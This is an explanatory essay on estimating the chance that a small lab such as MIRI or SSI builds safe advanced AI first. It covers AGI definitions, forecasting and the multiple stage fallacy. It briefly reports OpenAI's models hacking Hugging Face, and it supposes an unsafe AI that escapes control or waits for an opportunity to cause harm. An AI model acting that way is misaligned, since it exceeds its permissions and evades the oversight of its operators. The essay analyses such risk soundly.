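# Can a small organisation be expected to build safe AI first? Estimating the probability

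## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Since 2000 several organisations have set out to build a safe artificial intelligence more capable than people before anyone else builds a dangerous one. Some have been charities with a handful of staff. Others are companies that have raised billions of dollars but have only a small fraction of the staff and computers of the largest AI developers. Estimates of the chance that such a group succeeds have differed by many orders of magnitude, even for the same organisation in the same few years.

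That organisation was usually the Singularity Institute, a small American charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2012 people had repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had until then concentrated on fields such as international aid, to assess it. GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, responded in May of that year with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He declined to recommend the charity and wrote that he saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the task they had set themselves. A donor who read the review still had to decide whether to give, and that decision depended partly on the probability that a group this small would do what it proposed.

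### What the group proposed to build

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. It includes both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means roughly human-level AI, and superintelligence, which is well beyond that level. The boundaries are loose. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people would one day see the model as an early stage of AGI, but the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* noted that AGI has no generally agreed definition.

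Safe AI is advanced AI whose behaviour stays acceptable to people even when it is too capable for them to correct by force. Most of the difficulty comes from having to get such a system right the first time, whereas a company can switch off or retrain a chatbot that misbehaves. The Singularity Institute called its goal Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent. Researchers now more often speak of alignment, the task of keeping a system's actions consistent with human goals and intentions.

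Some people expect the first advanced AI to matter far more than later ones because AI research is intellectual work. A system that could do this research could help build a successor that would do it better. The institute used the term "seed AI" for a program meant to improve itself in this way. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a MIRI research fellow imagined a few hundred AI systems working at 1,200 times human speed. At that rate, fifty years of thinking takes about half a month. The research fellow offered this as a reason for hope, since such systems could also work on safety, but it also means that a developer might turn a lead of a few weeks into one of decades. An AI that far ahead could reshape the world before anyone could stop it, and a second system, however well designed, would arrive too late to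 matter. If progress is more gradual, or if several developers stay close together, being first matters less.

In 2000 this was speculation. By November 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, was telling prospective shareholders that it might be about to meet its own definition of progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193*. Two weeks later, in *AI #195*, he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not.

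Karnofsky set out the institute's reasons for thinking that such a system might be unsafe without special care, then criticised them. The institute expected an advanced AI to have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and to act to raise the score. What people value is a tiny part of what is possible, so a rule written without great care would probably leave out something important, and a very powerful system would then pursue the rule at the expense of whatever was missing. For example, a program that scores outcomes by how few complaints a company receives would give a very high score to closing the complaints office. Karnofsky thought that the full argument skipped important steps.

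Developers today mostly train their systems on data and feedback instead of writing down a utility function, so the worry has changed form. Testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain, as Singh wrote in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026), and researchers have no comprehensive way to guarantee how an advanced system will behave in unfamiliar situations. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hindustan Times described the hack as inadvertent. The incident is good evidence that a well-funded developer can fail to prevent unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence about systems too capable for anyone to stop, because people could still stop these models.

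### From the Singularity Institute to SSI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Until 2006, its tax forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In April 2001 the institute began to take tax-deductible donations. In his announcement, published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky described the institute's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. The founders meant this literally, and that summer they launched a new programming language, Flare, to help with the work. They cancelled it in 2003.

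The institute's stated aim changed over the years. In 2007 it added fostering a research community to its mission, and in 2010 it put developing the theory of safe self-improving AI first. From 2013 the mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the institute would build such a system itself only "as necessary". Estimates of its odds from 2001 and 2013 therefore concern rather different undertakings.

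Outsiders were publicly questioning the plan by 2008. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote that one small group attempting a harder version of the problem was unlikely to succeed first. Three later arguments drew more attention.

- **2010.** A LessWrong contributor criticised Yudkowsky's confidence in his own importance in *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), and the discussion underneath produced the figure of less than one in a billion. In 2014 the critic added a note that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.
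- **2012.** Karnofsky's review followed more than a year of contact, including a 2011 correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute. Dario Amodei, who would later co-found Anthropic, joined the first call. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft of the review and accepted many of the complaints, especially those about its past competence as an organisation.
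- **2013.** Another LessWrong contributor asked what lay behind the claim that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success. Yudkowsky replied that success meant, most obviously, actually constructing a Friendly AI.

By then the idea was spreading to groups with far more money. OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with nearly $1 billion in funding according to The Next Web. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, free of any need to make a profit. Its founders wanted the technology spread widely, whereas the Singularity Institute had planned for one carefully designed system. In the copy of the statement that Conn (2015) published in *OpenAI Announced*, AI is to be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely"; the version on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

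Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI systems that are reliable, interpretable and steerable. The company has since argued that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Fortune, 2024). Its declared purpose is close to the Singularity Institute's original one. SSI states on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Singh, citing The Economist, counted 29 independent research laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Their aims differ, and only some of them put safety first.

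### Who needs the number

Donors, job seekers, investors and governments all have reasons to want an estimate, but they can tolerate very different amounts of error. The table gives plausible responses to three probabilities that a small lab builds safe AI first.

| | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1% (1 in 100) | 20% (1 in 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Gives only if very large stakes can make up for very long odds, or if the research is worth having anyway | Compares the group with others working on the same danger | Gives, and urges larger donors to follow |
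| Job seeker | Looks elsewhere, unless the pay or training is reason enough | Joins if the research would still be useful after another lab wins | Treats the post as one of the most important on offer |
| Investor | Buys only for what the staff or technology might fetch | Needs a payoff of 100 times the price | Needs a payoff of five times the price |
| Government | Applies ordinary company law | Watches small labs as a group | Wants inspections, strong security and regular contact with this lab |

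For a donor, the size of the gift matters as well as the project's chance of success. If a gift covers 1% of a charity's spending on a project, and the chance of success rises in proportion to spending, then a gift to a project with a 20% chance of success has a one in 500 chance of making the difference. If the project's chance is 1%, the gift's is one in 10,000, and if the project's is 0.01%, the gift's is one in a million. Even a chance that small does not by itself rule out giving. The research fellow in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* pointed out that governments had spent more than $100 million on asteroids, although the risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about one in 100 million a year. Karnofsky rejected the claim that an infinitesimal chance would be enough, and noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it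 too.

Job seekers cannot spread their risk across labs as donors can, since most people hold one job at a time. They also have to consider their job prospects if the lab fails. SSI discourages its staff from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. That may make it hard for them to show the next employer a few years of work there.

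The investor's sum is the easiest to check. Singh gives a reported valuation for SSI of $32 billion. Leave aside tax, delay and the issue of new shares, and suppose that the company is worth nothing unless it succeeds. To break even on average, an investor who buys at that price then needs success to be worth $32 billion divided by its probability:

- at 20%, $160 billion;
- at 1%, $3.2 trillion, or more than twice the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued OpenAI in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz;
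- at 0.01%, $320 trillion, or four times the $80 trillion that the MIRI research fellow gave in 2013 for the yearly output of the whole world.

Real investors can profit from a lab even if it doesn't build safe AI first. James Cham, a partner at a venture firm with no investment in SSI, called it "super-high risk" in the report by JNS, but a company like this might also sell its technology or be worth buying for its staff. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers use, took a substantial stake in July 2026, when SSI had no product. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggested that Nvidia would probably get its money back through SSI's purchases of its processors. So the price investors pay for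 a lab is a poor guide to how likely they think it is to build safe AI first.

Governments have to think about many labs at once. Only one organisation can be first, so the separate chances add up. If each of the 29 new laboratories had a 1% chance, there would be a 29% chance that one of them was first, and a government that watched only the biggest companies would be taking a considerable risk. At 0.01% each, the total is 0.29%. They cannot all have a 20% chance, because five such labs would already bring the total to 100%. Anyone who gives one small lab 20% has to explain why most of the others should get a much lower estimate.

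### Two ways to estimate

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. You could judge the promise by going through the plan: a week to strip out the old kitchen, two for pipes and wiring, two for cabinets and tiles, and one to finish. This is the inside view, an estimate from the details of the case. You could also ask the neighbours whether their kitchens were finished on time. If three of the last ten in the street were, the base rate (how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases) is 30%. An estimate that starts from the base rate takes the outside view. It allows for problems such as burst pipes and late deliveries even if nobody foresees them.

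The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that someone has to choose as comparable. If this builder has fitted five kitchens and finished four on time, that record gives 80%. Those cases resemble the new one more closely, but they are too few to give a reliable estimate. A sensible customer might start at 30% and raise the estimate somewhat for the builder's record, though sensible customers could differ on how much.

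Donors considering the Singularity Institute in 2012 had little direct evidence of its chances, because nobody had built advanced AI. They could use a base rate from another kind of venture, such as start-up companies or attempts to solve famous scientific problems. They could also take the inside view and judge the institute's theories directly, but there was no working system to test them on.

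## What would count as building safe AI first?

Neither kind of estimate is much use until people agree on the event they are estimating. In the arguments over the Singularity Institute they often had different events in mind, and "success" could mean any of these:

- (a) The organisation itself builds the first advanced AI, and that AI is safe.
- (b) Whoever builds the first advanced AI uses the organisation's work to design, train or test it.
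- (c) The organisation averts a catastrophe that would have happened if it had never existed.

An organisation that builds the first system uses its own work, so (a) is a special case of (b) and cannot be more probable. Event (b) can happen whether or not the AI is safe. Event (c) can happen without (a) or (b), for instance if the organisation persuades a government to stop a dangerous project. It can also fail to happen when (a) does, because a safe AI averts nothing if a rival was about to build one just as safe.

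An example with invented numbers shows how much the three probabilities can differ. Suppose a charity with twelve researchers and no computers for training large models publishes a good method for testing whether a model is concealing its aims. The charity's chance of being first is below one in a million, but the method is free and useful, so there might be a 60% chance that the first developer uses it. Even if the developer does, the charity usually averts no catastrophe, because someone else would have found the method, the AI would have been safe without it, or the AI is unsafe despite it. If the method makes the difference in one out of every 200 cases in which it is used, the chance of (c) is 0.3%.

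Suppose a lab has a 5% chance of being first and, if it is first, a 90% chance that its AI is safe. That makes (a) 4.5%. A further 25% chance that a rival is first and uses the lab's published work brings (b) to 30%. Without the lab, a rival would have been first. Suppose a rival's AI is safe 80% of the time, whatever happens at the lab. The lab then averts a catastrophe in a fifth of the 4.5%, which is 0.9%. If its published work averts a catastrophe in 1% of the cases where a rival is first and uses it, that adds 0.25 percentage points.

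| | (a) Builds it first, safely | (b) First developer uses its work | (c) Averts a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Under 0.0001% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Lab | 4.5% | 30% | 1.15% |

Two people who agree on every fact about the charity could therefore disagree about its chance of success, with one putting it at 60% and the other at less than one in a million. For the lab, (c) gives the smallest of the three probabilities, but even that 1.15% overstates the lab's net effect. The lab also has a 0.5% chance of being first with an unsafe AI, and in four-fifths of those cases a rival would have done better. A donor estimating the net effect therefore has to subtract 0.4 percentage points from the 1.15%.

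### How people slid from one event to another

The 2010 critic told Yudkowsky that he had less than one chance in a billion of "succeeding in playing a critical role on the Friendly AI project". A commenter replied that on one reading the probability was 1, since Yudkowsky was already the institute's main researcher. The same commenter suggested splitting the figure into the chances that anyone ever creates Friendly AI, that the institute contributes, and that Yudkowsky does, which makes the estimate a version of (b). Another commenter imagined about ten critical roles and asked how many people were qualified to fill them. The critic objected that this assumed Friendly AI would arrive before the unfriendly kind. The critic's own reasons, such as the poor record of amateurs in science, were mostly reasons to doubt (a).

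In 2013, Yudkowsky defined success as constructing a Friendly AI, which is also (a). He thought that people who did not intend to build one would avoid the hardest problems. But he said he would not count his life wasted if others reused MIRI's work after MIRI closed, or if a true history showed that MIRI had mattered. The first of these outcomes is (b), and the second could cover almost anything, because he did not specify how MIRI would have to matter.

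The questioner answered that the odds were very low even if one counted other organisations that benefited from MIRI's work, because the builders would get only one attempt and would be racing people with an easier problem. Better definitions would therefore not have ended that argument. Someone else asked how likely it was that MIRI had been valuable, given that the far future turned out well. That probability can be high even if a good future is unlikely. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a good future, and MIRI was valuable in half of the good futures, the answer is 50%, but the chance of a good future in which MIRI was valuable is only 5%.

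Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, considered (c), averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. He expected MIRI's effect to be far smaller than that of the whole effort to reduce AI risk, partly because others might have done the same work anyway and because MIRI might speed up dangerous research. Both possibilities lower (c) but barely affect (b).

By 2016, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, was describing the goal as ensuring that the first AGI designs developed by AI scientists are easy to align. MIRI could achieve this without building anything itself. This goal is more demanding than (b), since MIRI's work has to change the designs, and less demanding than (c), since a careless developer could still misuse a good design. Soares put the odds of achieving it above 1%. He could have been right even if the 2010 critic was right about (a).

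### Who was first?

If a small lab finishes its system on 1 March and announces it on 1 May, while a frontier lab finishes and announces on 1 April, the small lab is first to build but second to announce. *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?*, a market on the user-created prediction market site Manifold, resolves by the first credible announcement, even if scientists later dispute it, and counts same-day announcements as a tie. The completion date matters more for safety, because a system can start doing AI research before the public hears of it. But if a month's lead brings no lasting advantage, a better question is whether every advanced AI built in the first year or two is safe.

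Secrecy makes the dates harder to establish. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra with its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) counts only systems that have been publicly announced. The judge of Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* went by models that were accessible or whose abilities the judge could reliably learn about. SSI, which had no product in July 2026, could finish first and get no credit under rules like these.

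A small lab might also write software that directs a frontier lab's model, so that only the combination is capable enough to count. Such software can make a large difference. AGI Society reported that on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the goals of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was inclined in April 2026 to exclude outside software wrapped around existing models. A good reason to exclude it from event (a) too is that the frontier lab could alter or withdraw its model at any time, so the small lab would not control whether the system stayed safe. A small lab that has its own copy of the model and can retrain it has a much better claim to count.

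A small lab might also be bought before it finishes its system. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* treats DeepMind and its owner, Google, as one competitor. That is enough for someone who only wants to know which company wins, but not for a donor who backed a small lab because of its caution, since the new owner can overrule the cautious people. For (a), the test should probably be whether the lab's own leaders could still delay or stop the system on the day they completed it.

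### When is an AI advanced enough?

By some definitions, the race is already over. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, while other researchers think today's systems still lack essential abilities. According to Johnson, four scholars at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that human-level AI is already here. Todd noted in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind's researchers, who use a scale of levels, placed current systems at "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI. Anyone who accepts the earliest of these dates must put every small lab's chance at zero, because on that view a large company has already won.

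Companies have tried to define AGI in contracts, where vagueness can be expensive. Under an arrangement that began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the changes in wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify who decides whether a system qualifies or on what evidence. In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A company might meet that test with products well short of human ability, or build a superintelligence and fail the test because it sells nothing.

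In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed instead that OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). That arrangement was replaced after six months. Under the current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirmed that the clause had gone. Two rich companies with good reason to define AGI well therefore ended up using dates. But this is only weak evidence that the definition had proved unworkable, because the immediate cause of the change was reportedly OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon.

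Amazon may have its own AGI clause. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) described talks in which $35 billion depended on either a stock-market listing or an AGI milestone. The resulting agreement obliges Amazon to invest the $35 billion if a certain event occurs, but the companies blacked out the event's definition in the public filing, according to the news site GeekWire.

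Forecasting sites have to publish their definitions, and many rely on announcements. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a market on the trading app Solflare, pays out if a company officially states that it has achieved AGI; "near-AGI" is not enough. Solflare settles *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* on OpenAI's word. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country. Announcements are easy to date, but they depend on what people choose to say. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI's Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there", without offering a definition or test. Traders could disagree over whether a personal opinion counts as an official statement.

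Definitions based on tests also have problems. Metaculus defines "weakly general" AI by four criteria, one of which is a conversation test equivalent to the Loebner Prize's silver medal. Nobody runs that competition any more, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* pointed out, and Metaculus had to resolve *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "ambiguous". The choice of criteria also moves the forecast by years. In 2026 the middle estimate on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the stricter version. Even the stricter version may be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with only a handful of traders, implied a 76% chance that the system meeting the criteria would not deserve to be called general AI.

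### Could anyone tell that it was safe?

Years without a disaster cannot prove that a system is safe. Suppose people give a new system a 70% chance of being safe, and an unsafe system has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster that shows it is unsafe. An unsafe system then has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a disaster. After five such years, the chance that the system is safe has risen only to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.59), or about 80%. It takes twenty years to reach 95%. If an unsafe system can wait for a good opportunity, years without a disaster are even weaker evidence that it is safe.

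Forecasters can avoid this problem by specifying a date and a definite harm. Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and 168 forecasters put the chance at 1%. But an AI could take power from people without killing them all, and forecasters have less reason to predict extinction because nobody would be left to credit them if they were right. The 1% is therefore a poor guide to how likely the first advanced AI is to be safe.

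Without a date by which the question must be settled, the record of settled forecasts becomes misleading. If judges record "unsafe" after a catastrophe and otherwise leave the question open, every settled case will be a catastrophe, and forecasters who expected safety will appear to have forecast badly, however good their judgement was. Estimates of P(safe | first), the chance that an organisation's AI is safe if the organisation is first, can also be scored only if the organisation is first. If that has a 1% chance of happening, 99 in 100 such forecasts will, on average, never be scored. For example, Metaculus asked forecasters when AGI would arrive if three AI labs constrained their models' capabilities before 2026. The labs did not, so Metaculus annulled the question.

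Even a clear result would teach little about very small probabilities. A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives SSI a 1% chance of building safe AI first and another gives it a one in a billion chance. If SSI does not build it first, they score 0.0001 and practically 0. If SSI does, they score 0.98 and 1.00, which are both very poor, although the first forecaster thought the event ten million times likelier than the second did. A logarithmic score would separate them sharply if SSI built safe AI first, but hardly at all if it did not.

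The usual remedy is to check calibration over many forecasts. About one in a hundred of the events to which someone gives 1% should happen. The check needs many forecasts because, even if 1% is exactly right, there is a 5% chance that 300 such events all fail to happen. Advanced AI will be built for the first time only once, so forecasters have to show their calibration on other questions, such as whether a lab will train a model of a given ability by next year.

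Event (c) never settles at all, because nobody can observe the world in which the organisation did not exist.

### A template

For event (a), a forecaster could ask, "Will this organisation complete the first AI that passes this test by this date, and will that AI then cause none of these harms for this many years?" The table specifies the test, date, harms and number of years for SSI. The numbers are debatable, but a forecaster should fix them before giving a probability.

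| Part of the question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Organisation | SSI, provided that its own leaders can still delay or stop the system on the day they complete it |
| Built | SSI trained the model, or holds a copy that it can retrain without anyone's permission |
| Advanced | The system matches the median professional on week-long tasks in 45 of 50 occupations that need no physical work |
| First | The earliest completion date that dated records support, including records of secret systems; two dates within 30 days are a tie, and each lab gets half |
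| Safe | For ten years, the system causes no disaster with more than 1,000 deaths through behaviour its operators did not intend, and never escapes their control |
| Deadline | 31 December 2040 for completion, and ten years more for safety |
| If nobody succeeds by the deadline | The answer for (a) is no; a separate forecast of P(first), which assumes that somebody builds advanced AI, stays open |
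| Judge | A named panel, with named substitutes |

The substitutes are worth the trouble. A Manifold user called RemNi created the question *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and later deleted the account, so the site's moderators had to piece together the rules from old comments. For event (b), the panel would look for named pieces of the organisation's work in the first developer's technical records. For (c), it can only publish its own estimate, with reasons, of what would have happened otherwise.

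## Can the probability be built up from separate steps?

An organisation achieves event (a), building the first advanced AI and making it safe, only if three things happen. Somebody has to build advanced AI within the period, this organisation has to do it before anyone else, and its AI has to be safe. The probability is the product of three factors:

P(success) = P(advanced AI is built in the period) × P(first) × P(safe | first)

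Suppose the years to 2040 could go in 1,000 equally likely ways, and that somebody builds advanced AI in 800 of them, a small lab is first in 8 of those 800, and its AI is safe in 4 of those 8. These three steps have probabilities of 80%, 1% and 50%, which multiply to 0.4%, or 4 in 1,000.

P(first) is a share of the 800 futures in which somebody builds advanced AI. A forecaster who works out the lab's share of all 1,000 gets 0.8%, which already allows for the possibility that nobody builds it. Multiplying 0.8% by 80% would count that possibility twice. The mistake lowers the estimate by only a fifth here, but by a factor of 20 for a sceptic who thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone builds advanced AI.

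P(safe | first) is harder to judge, because it concerns only the 8 futures in which a small lab has beaten companies with many times its money. Something surprising must have happened in those futures. Perhaps the lab found a much better method, its rivals stopped, or it skipped tests that slowed everyone else down. A better method might make the AI safer, but skipping tests would probably make it more dangerous. Forecasters who only ask how careful the lab seems today leave out the effect of how it came first.

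### One in a billion

The 2010 critic of the Singularity Institute put Yudkowsky's chance of playing a critical role at less than one in a billion, without using a formula. Yudkowsky asked what the critic knew about Friendly AI that he himself did not. Others on LessWrong tried to break the estimate into separate steps.

The commenter who imagined ten critical places split the probability into two steps. The first was the chance of AGI in the "not-too-distant future", which the commenter put at 80% but took as 1% for the sake of argument. The second assumed that the ten places go at random to people who might plausibly do the work. With N candidates, Yudkowsky's chance is then 0.01 × 10 ÷ N. For that to be as low as one in a billion, there would have to be 100 million candidates about as well qualified as he was. The commenter estimated that 3.3 million people worked in all computer and mathematical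 occupations, and guessed that one in 100 of them had heard of Friendly AI. That leaves 33,000 candidates and a chance of about three in a million.

The critic fairly objected that "not-too-distant future" was too vague, but a deadline would have fixed that. Someone else added that the probabilities for all periods in the Earth's history can total at most 100%, so most periods must have a tiny one. That justifies a tiny probability for a 50-year period picked at random, but it is a weak reason for assigning one in 2010, when thousands of people were working on AI with computers that improved every year.

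The critic's second objection was that researchers are not interchangeable. Productivity in pure mathematics varies by many orders of magnitude, the critic wrote, and the same was probably true of work on Friendly AI. If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, a typical candidate's chance is far below the average, so the commenter was wrong to share out the places equally. But the critic was also unsure how good Yudkowsky was. Even a 10% chance that he was as good as the average candidate would give him at least a tenth of the average candidate's chance. To put his chance much lower than that, the critic had to be nearly certain that he was not that good.

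The third objection was that unsafe AI might come first, a possibility the commenter had left out. But this lowers everybody's chance, so it is evidence more about the difficulty of the problem than about Yudkowsky. The table applies both corrections to the commenter's calculation, using illustrative values.

| Step | Very pessimistic | Less extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds advanced AI in the period | 1% | 80% |
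| An average candidate gets one of the ten places | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Correction for talent | Divide by 100 | Divide by 10 |
| Safe AI comes before unsafe AI | 10% | 30% |
| Result | 3 in a billion | 7 in a million |

With one critical place instead of ten, the pessimistic column gives 0.3 in a billion. So the critic's figure can be reached, though some of the replies implied it couldn't. But the critic had to be extremely pessimistic at every step to reach it, and the answer rises by a factor of more than 2,000 if the estimates are merely discouraging.

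A second commenter multiplied a different set of probabilities to get one in 10,000: a 10% chance that AGI is easy enough for the world to build within a few decades, a 1% chance that a team of supergeniuses could then build Friendly AGI first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would assemble such a team. The commenter did not insist on this model, but pointed out that it matters even to someone who mostly disbelieves it. If you give 90% weight to an estimate of one in a billion and 10% weight to an estimate of one in 10,000, your overall estimate is about one in 100,000.

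The critic answered that similar remarks could justify nearly anything. The critic has a point, since anyone can invent a model with a generous answer and ask for a 10% weight. But to keep the total probability below one in a billion, the critic had to give the generous model a weight below one in 100,000. It is hard to be that sure that a rough but sensible calculation is wrong.

The critic also said that Yudkowsky's chance would be several orders of magnitude higher, perhaps one in a million, if he showed he could attract and work well with collaborators, including leading academics. Another commenter pointed out that if the chance is one in a million with that ability and less than one in a billion overall, the chance that he has the ability must be below one in 1,000. The commenter asked whether the critic would bet at those odds, given that the institute had already attracted visiting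 fellows and well-known speakers. The critic then decided that one in a million had been far too high, because the world is so complicated that anyone's chance of preventing a catastrophe is very small.

The critic distrusted this kind of calculation and thought intuition was often more reliable. Yet the calculation showed that two of the critic's intuitions were inconsistent, though not which one was wrong. The critic withdrew the criticisms in 2014 because MIRI had changed substantially, but gave no new probability.

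### Karnofsky's hidden steps

In his 2012 review, Karnofsky objected that the institute's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". A conjunctive claim is true only if all of its parts are true. "It will rain on Saturday and the match will go ahead and our team will win" is less likely than any of its parts, though the extra detail may make it easier to picture.

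He thought the institute's theory of Friendliness would matter only if AI jumped from specialised programs to something far more capable than people. He considered a jump unlikely because computers already beat people at some tasks and the list was growing steadily. Without a jump, specialised tools might become good enough to help people prepare for advanced AI, and anything written in 2012 would then be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Even if there was a jump, friendliness might come with intelligence. For example, his impression was that people could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

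If he was right, the theory had less than a 10% chance of mattering to whoever built the first advanced AI. That is a serious objection to expecting event (b), in which the first developer uses the organisation's work, and to any claim that the theory would avert a catastrophe. Its effect on event (a) is less clear. If friendliness comes with intelligence, P(safe | first) rises for every developer, including the institute, and only the difference the institute makes is reduced.

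Karnofsky's alternatives have several steps too. Tools would make the theory useless only if they became good at safety research before anyone built a dangerous system, and developers used them for it. He did not claim to have a tight case, and said the institute's arguments were too vague to allow one. Events since 2012 have supported part of what he said. AI has improved through a long series of models, most somewhat better than the last, and developers now use AI in their research. But friendliness has not simply come with intelligence, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

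### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Yudkowsky called this the multiple stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki he contributed to, illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%, and he won the nomination.

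Silver may have been right that the nomination was unlikely. According to Arbital, he probably erred by judging the last two stages by what he thought of Trump in August 2015. He should have imagined a Trump who had already won the first four and was therefore a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Raising the combined probability of the last two stages to 75%, while leaving the first four at 50% each, raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%.

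This mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. Yudkowsky described two others. People overlook alternative routes, so they treat some optional stages as necessary. (Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place because Trump had collected so many delegates.) People also prefer moderate probabilities. If the right value of P(safe | first) is 50% and someone divides it into ten steps, each step needs a probability of about 93%. Someone who cautiously gives each step 80% ends up with 11%.

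Yudkowsky thought forecasters should give up the method, which he called "a doomed methodology". Silver's forecast doesn't show that on its own, since a forecaster who gives 2% to 50 different events should expect one of them to happen. Multiplying probabilities is also valid if the figures are right. One LessWrong commenter imagined a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because once you have seen a blue bean you know the colour of the rest. Someone who uses one third for every draw gets practically zero, because the figure for each of the 99 draws after the first should be 1.

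Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. The blogger jefftk, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that every probability was conditional on the earlier steps, as a footnote had explained. He saw no serious alternative route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the answer needed to be for him to sign up. He admitted that it is hard to adjust a probability far enough for events one has only imagined, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

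In defence of the method, jefftk pointed to companies that estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers. They estimate each step, such as opening a page or entering an address, and do much better than by guessing the total. But a company can measure how many of its thousands of visitors complete each step. Nobody can do that for advanced AI, so the method's success for companies is only weak evidence that it would work there. His other reason, that listing the steps makes people notice obstacles they would otherwise forget, applies better to AI.

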